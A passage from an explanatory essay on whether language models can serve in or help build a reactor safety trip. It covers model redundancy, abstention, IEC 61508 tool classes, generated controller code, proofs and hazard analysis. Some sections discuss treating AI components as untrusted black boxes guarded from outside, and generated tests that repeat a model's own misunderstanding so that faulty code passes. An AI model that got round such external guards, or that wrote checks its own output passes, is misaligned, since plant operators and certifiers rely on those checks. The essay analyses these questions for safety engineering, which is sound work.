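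This conclusion is too pessimistic for a trip, which does not need a majority of models to agree. If each legal question were a report of lost cooling and any model could trip the reactor, the 15 models would miss 1.6 per cent of reports, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best single model. But there would also be more false trips. If the models' mistakes on ordinary messages never coincided, the 15 would cause about 550 needless shutdowns a year on the large site. Requiring two out of three models to agree would prevent most of these, but even if the models were fully independent and each missed 5 per cent of real reports, this arrangement would miss 0.7 per cent of them.

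The owner can estimate b for a particular pair of models by giving both the same 1,000 reports. If each misses 50, they should have only two or three misses in common when their failures are independent, and about 26 when half the misses have a common cause. The test can distinguish these cases, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of report in the test. An unfamiliar dialect or a new name for the pump could affect both models even if their misses in the test rarely coincided. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that nobody can validate an assumption of independent failures.

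A second language model is therefore a poor choice to pair with the first. A flow switch in the cooling-water pipe works on a different principle, so wording that causes an error in the model cannot affect the switch. The switch also detects most losses of cooling directly, so the model may add little once the switch is in place.

### When the model is unsure

The owner can add "unsure" as a third permitted output and pass messages marked that way to an operator, so the model does not have to decide about every message.

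Suppose the model would otherwise miss 0.05 of real reports and answers "unsure" to three in five of these. It then wrongly dismisses only 0.02. The operator sees the other 0.03 and misses a tenth of them, or 0.003. But the model may also become unsure about reports that it would have recognised. If this happens on another 0.05 of reports, the operator misses 0.005 of those. The PFD is then

0.02 + 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.028.

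In this example, abstention nearly halves the PFD, but the PFD is still more than five times the pressure trip's limit. Abstention also relies on the operator, whom the analysis may already have credited for answering the alarm.

The owner could avoid relying on the operator by treating "unsure" as a command to trip. That would lower the PFD to 0.02, but it would be impractical on a busy site. If the model is unsure about only one ordinary message in 1,000, the large site will get ten such answers a day, and no plant can shut down that often. An operator can check ten messages a day, although people may stop reading them carefully when nearly all turn out to be harmless.

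Abstention also doesn't prevent misses when the model is confident, and the attractive wrong answers in the Colombian law study suggest that these may be common. Instead of relying on one model's confidence, the owner could treat disagreement between two models as a warning sign. This would catch no more real reports than letting either model trip the reactor, because when both models miss the same report, they both answer "do not trip". But a false alarm from only one model would lead to a question for the operator instead of a shutdown.

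### Guards, safety cases and the comparison with people

How much credit a model deserves depends partly on whether engineers should try to establish trust in it at all. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should aim for the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking or guarding them from outside while they run. In their view, testing is not enough, because engineers need to know how a critical system works and how it fails.

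Feakins and colleagues argue that every output of a language model is a kind of "hallucination", since the model generates text instead of looking it up. Further training suppresses the harmful and useless outputs, but imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of defects that are each rare. The crew's messages present the same difficulty, since each odd wording is rare but odd wordings together may be common. An instruction to the model doesn't count as an outside check either, and they cite a comparison of such instructions to "a fox guarding the henhouse".

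Bloomfield and Rushby allow a guard to contain AI where conventional software cannot do the job, as when a car has to perceive its surroundings. They want such a guard to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. The reactor's owner has little reason to use this exception, since a pressure sensor works without AI. One-way authority fits their approach well, because a conventional trip limits the harm from the model's misses.

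Researchers at the University of York put more emphasis on the safety argument for the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) connect arguments about the model, the system around it, and the ethics of using the AI system. They expect engineers to consider whether users will rely on the system too much or too little. They also point out that a monitor can reduce the model's contribution to the risk, which may reduce the evidence needed about the model.

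One of their examples is a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The system must identify 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument captures and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The first requirement comes from the hazard of a missed fire, and the second from the hazard of sending firefighters to the wrong place. The reactor's owner could write similar requirements for the message-reading model, with separate limits on missed reports and needless shutdowns.

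The owner could argue for a modest credit in a safety case, but the safety case would not supply missing evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on tests of the finished model. They note that engineers consider aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout development, not just because they did not crash in tests. The buyer of a general-purpose model knows little about its development, so this standard is hard to meet even for a credit of a factor of ten. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who point to a lack of robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. An official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise.

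The two groups disagree less about the reactor than about AI in general. Both would keep the pressure trip. Bloomfield and Rushby would put most of the effort into the trip and the wiring, while the York researchers would also ask for a traceable argument about the model. An owner who claims no credit for the model can reasonably follow Bloomfield and Rushby, but one who claims a factor of ten needs that argument too, because the plant then partly relies on the model.

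A sharper dispute took place on the System Safety mailing list. Les Chambers objected that nobody had prescribed measures for evaluating the safety integrity of a language model, and that its behaviour was a mystery even to its creators. Jones (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, answered each point with "The same can be said about humans." Jones added that traffic engineering has many rules that people treat as scientific although no research supports them.

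In a later thread, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) rejected Chambers' suggestion that language models were inevitably replacing conventional code in safety-critical systems. Nobody he knew who was working on the third edition of IEC 61508 could see how a deep neural network would meet the standard's software requirements. Many of them were instead working on ISO/IEC 22440 and its rules for "encapsulated" networks. That approach resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

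Jones is right that plants rely on operators whom nobody can fully specify, but plants also limit that reliance. Even HSE's best figure for an operator is twice the reactor trip's limit. The comparison therefore supports giving a model about as much credit as an operator if it performs as well and meets the same conditions, but it does not support a claim of SIL 2.

Showing that a model performs as well as an operator may be easier in one respect, because testers can run a model through thousands of simulated emergencies in a day. An operator can take part in only a few realistic drills a year. However, each new version of the model has to earn its credit again, whereas an operator keeps their experience from year to year.

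## Can a model help to build a safety function that is then certified?

A language model used only during development does not need safety credit in the plant. It could, for example, write the program for the reactor's pressure trip. The trip's small computer would then run that program without the model, and the certifier would judge the program.

TR 5469 puts this at usage level B1 because the trip acts automatically. Using a model to help build a display that only gives advice would be B2. The level depends on the function, not on what the model contributes to it, so a model that writes the whole trip program and one that only suggests extra tests are both at B1.

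The classification table in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, read literally, rules out a class III model at both levels, even if engineers check every line it writes. That is hard to justify, because a review or a test works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program. IEC 61508's rules for development tools are more useful here because they depend on whether a tool's errors can reach the finished software.

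### How IEC 61508 classifies development tools

EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the certifier UL Solutions, describes the tool classes in edition 2 and a draft scheme for edition 3. The classes roughly correspond:

| Edition 2 | Draft of edition 3 | What the tool's errors can do | Language model at the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | TIC1 | Contribute nothing to the executable code (T1), or matter little compared with human errors (TIC1) | Tidies the wording of documents |
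| T2 | TIC2 | Leave a fault in the software undetected | Writes tests for the trip program |
| T3 | TIC3 | Put a fault into the software | Writes the trip program |

Edition 2 requires evidence that a T3 tool, such as a compiler, conforms to its specification or documentation. Nobody can provide this evidence for a general-purpose language model. But the standard also calls for effective measures against failures that faults in a tool could cause. For a language model, these measures would be reviews and tests of the code it writes.

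EL-Sayed criticises edition 2 for not scaling its requirements for T2 and T3 tools with the SIL, and for requiring no qualification of T1 tools even where their errors could affect safety. A language model that drafts safety requirements could be classed as T1 and so need no qualification, because edition 2 lists requirements tools that do not generate code as an example of T1.

Edition 3 addresses tools in a new Annex H, which is mandatory in the IEC's 2025 draft. In the version that EL-Sayed presented in November 2024, the confidence a developer needs in a tool also depends on the safety impact and on how the developer would detect the tool's errors. For a code generator at the second of four impact grades, which presumably corresponds to SIL 2, there are three cases:

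- If checks on the generated code itself would detect the errors, the draft sets no minimum confidence level.
- If only checks on something derived from that code would detect them, such as tests of the compiled program, the tool needs level 1.
- If neither kind of check would detect them, it needs level 2.

At the highest impact grade, the levels are 1, 3 and 4. Level 1 mainly requires a plan for using the tool and proper user documentation. From level 3 upward, the draft highly recommends evidence of how the tool's developers specified and verified it, which the maker of a language model could hardly supply. Developers who use a language model as a tool therefore have a strong reason to check its output thoroughly, and the certifier has to decide whether those checks are good enough.

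The model's output could take three forms:

| Product | What the certifier examines | What no longer depends on the model | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional code, verified in the usual way | Requirements, code, reviews and test records | How the program runs, and the tests if somebody else wrote them | Faults that reviews and tests miss, and wrong requirements |
| Code with a machine-checked proof | The formal specification, the proof checker, its assumptions and the compiler | The evidence that the code meets the specification | A wrong specification, and differences between the proved program and the one that runs |
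| A distilled decision table or small classifier | Every row of the table, or the classifier's test results and any proofs | How the component turns inputs into outputs | Wrong answers copied from the large model, and cases that its examples did not cover |

### Conventional code

Some faults in generated code are easy to find. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chat services for checksum programs that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules against ambiguous and unsafe uses of C++. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long and contained between 13 and 67 violations. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

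The study gave each service only one prompt, which is too few to rank them, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. Newer models have also replaced those that Umer tested. More importantly, an ordinary analysis program found the violations, so a certifier would not have to trust the model to follow the rules. But code that follows every MISRA rule can still open the vent at the wrong pressure.

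Errors in behaviour are harder to find. Industrial controllers work in short cycles called scans. In each scan, they read their inputs, run their program and set their outputs. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write controller programs for 301 tasks, using four methods. They compared the outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. About 84 per cent of the programs compiled, but only 72 per cent behaved correctly.

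Of the 157 faulty programs, a check of only the final scan would have missed 98, and a check of every fifth scan would have missed 34. Similarly, a tester who looked only at the final state of a feed valve would miss a fault that made the trip program close the valve, reopen it briefly and close it again.

When the models wrote the code directly, they succeeded on 87 per cent of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49 per cent of tasks where it had more than 80. A pressure trip is a short program, so a model would probably write it well. But an engineer could write it in an afternoon, and the reviews and tests would take just as long either way.

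Who writes the tests matters more. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran generated controller programs in a simulated plant. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 84 per cent of the easy cases but only 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment. Four methods that added automatic checking did not consistently improve the results.

With one of those methods, a program passed all its checks but could never hand over a workpiece. It would not release the workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it, and the receiver could confirm that only after the release. The automatically generated checks contained the same misunderstanding. OpenAI has since released better models, but a better model can still misread a requirement and repeat the mistake in its tests. At the reactor, someone other than the model should therefore write the tests from the safety requirements,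 without looking at the code.

*Automated Control Logic Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues, 2024), an early study, shows another weakness of generated tests. GPT-4 wrote tests for ten controller components of at most 200 lines each. The tests executed most statements in the simpler components, but many of the expected results were wrong. GPT-4 saw only the code and no specification, so even if all its expected results had been correct for that code, the tests could not have revealed that the code did the wrong thing.

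*SafeFlow*, a poster by Jelidi, Kajmakovic and colleagues on a project with Siemens, reports 93 per cent correctness for generated controller test code. The poster does not define correctness, so a certifier could not use the figure. A single percentage also does not separate tests that wrongly reject good code, which only wastes time, from tests that accept a fault, which is dangerous.

### Code with a machine-checked proof

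A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. The developer writes a formal specification, the model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step.

Models have recently become very good at proving statements about code. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. It proved or refuted the statements in all 189 tasks of one established test set and 597 of 600 in another. They then built a harder set from Rust programs translated into Lean. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000. Their method deliberately generates some false statements, so some of the remaining 47.3 per cent may have been false.

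The certifier does not have to trust the model for any of these proofs. Ganguly and colleagues fixed each statement beforehand so that the model could not replace it with an easier one, and the final check rejected proofs with gaps or unapproved assumptions. Anyone can repeat that check without the model. The guarantee depends on the statement, the permitted assumptions and Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs.

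Proof tools also exist for ordinary controller languages. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes an open-source tool that can prove a property for any number of scans. It does this by induction, showing that the property holds for the first few scans and that whenever it has held for that many scans in a row, it holds for the next one.

However, such a proof may not apply to the program in the plant. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) notes that existing controller verifiers use an abstract model, often with 32-bit or unlimited integers, while the actual controller may use smaller ones. Suppose the trip averages two pressure readings in millibars and has a limit of 18,000. Two readings of 18,500 add up to 37,000, which a 16-bit controller stores as −28,536. The average is then −14,268, far below the limit, so the trip fails on every such demand. A test on the real controller would reveal this error, but a proof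 that assumed 32-bit integers would not.

A proof cannot reveal that a specification is wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications written by people. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 tasks, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In another 13 tasks, the written description had more than one reasonable reading. On tasks with sound specifications, the best system produced a program and a proof that it met the specification up to 96.2 per cent of the time. For small programs like these, writing the right specification is now harder than proving that the code meets it.

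A specification might require the program to trip the reactor within 500 milliseconds if the pressure is too high and the sensor signal is valid. A program that does nothing when the signal is invalid would meet this specification, but a broken sensor would then disable the trip. The developers would still have to compare the specification with the hazard analysis and validate the finished trip. Both tasks are manageable for a pressure trip, whose formal specification may take less than a page.

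### A small component distilled from a large model

Distillation uses a large model's answers to build a smaller component. The reactor's owner could have a language model label 50,000 past messages by whether they report lost cooling, and then fit a decision table or a small classifier to the labels. Only the smaller component would run in the plant.

A table with four yes-or-no inputs has 16 rows, so reviewers could check each one against the safety requirements. They would not need to know where the table came from and could probably treat it as class I. A classifier with a few thousand parameters is harder to review, although engineers can sometimes prove properties of networks that small. But if the classifier needs a language model to convert each message into numbers first, the language model still runs in the plant and the design is at level A1, not B1.

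The small component may also copy the large model's mistakes. Suppose the language model labels 98 per cent of messages correctly and the classifier agrees with it on 99 per cent. The classifier could be right on anything from 97 to 99 per cent of messages, so people must label the test messages to measure its accuracy. If the classifier replaces the pressure trip and reads free text, it needs the same roughly 600 failure-free tests as a language model, and it will probably handle unfamiliar wording worse.

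### Language models in hazard analysis

A specification may be wrong because the hazard analysis missed a danger or rated it too low. Several studies have tested whether language models can help with hazard analysis, though newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) had six models assign the performance level that ISO 13849-1 requires for a hazard. It used 100 descriptions in the standard's own wording and 100 that a safety engineer wrote in ordinary workplace language, and ran each test five times. When the prompt included the standard's rules, every model was at least 92 per cent accurate on the standard wording. Without the rules, several models reached only about 55 to 60 per cent on the engineer's descriptions. Instructions to reason step by step did not make up for the missing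 rules, since accuracy on the standard wording then ranged from 40 to 99 per cent.

Each of the standard's three ratings has two options, so an ordinary program can look up the eight combinations without error. A model is useful only for suggesting the three ratings from a description, and an engineer should confirm them. If the model rates a crushing hazard too low and nobody notices, the developers may correctly build and verify a safety function that is too weak.

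In *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), ChatGPT analysed the risks of four kinds of machine, including motorised gates and printing presses. Its results fully matched the reference analyses only after an expert gave feedback, so the study doesn't show how many hazards the model would miss without it. But ChatGPT also suggested scenarios that were not in the reference analyses. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety* (Seldon, 2025) compared models' hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers, and likewise concluded that the models can support engineers but not replace them.

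The safest arrangement is for engineers to complete their own analysis and then ask the model what they have missed. The model may identify a hazard that would otherwise have had no safety function, and a poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes of their time.

### A form instead of free text

The owner of the message-reading trip could use a language model in this way to help design a trip that doesn't need one. The model could search years of shift logs for the ways cooling has failed, and engineers could turn its findings into a short form on the control room's screens and the technicians' handheld devices. The form might have boxes for "pump stopped", "no flow in the return line", "cooling valve stuck shut" and "leak in the cooling circuit". Conventional logic would trip the reactor as soon as somebody ticked a box and confirmed it.

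Testers could try all 16 combinations of the four boxes, and a reviewer could read the whole program. The wording of a message could not affect its output. An attacker with a crew member's account could still send a false report, but could not suppress a real one with a misleading message.

The form would not replace the pressure trip, though, because the crew can still report too late. With the earlier figures of 2 per cent for late reports and 0.44 per cent for the hardware, the PFD is about 0.024, nearly five times the reactor's limit. The form could at most be an extra layer with modest credit, and only if the analysis does not already credit the crew.

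The owner would also lose the attraction of free text, which is that a language model can notice a report in a message written for another purpose, such as a log entry that the return line has gone cold. The form works only if a person recognises the danger, opens the form and decides to shut down the reactor. That person could more simply press an emergency stop button. The form also has no box for a fault that nobody foresaw, and a technician who only thinks the line "feels a bit cool" may not tick anything.

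A language model outside the safety function could recover part of this loss. It could read the ordinary messages and, when one seems to describe lost cooling, open the form on the writer's screen. The person would still decide and the conventional logic would still trip the reactor, so the owner would claim no credit for the model. If the model missed a message, the crew could open the form themselves, as long as they did not rely on the model to do it. The owner could check this by turning the model off in some drills and counting how often the crew still filled in the form.
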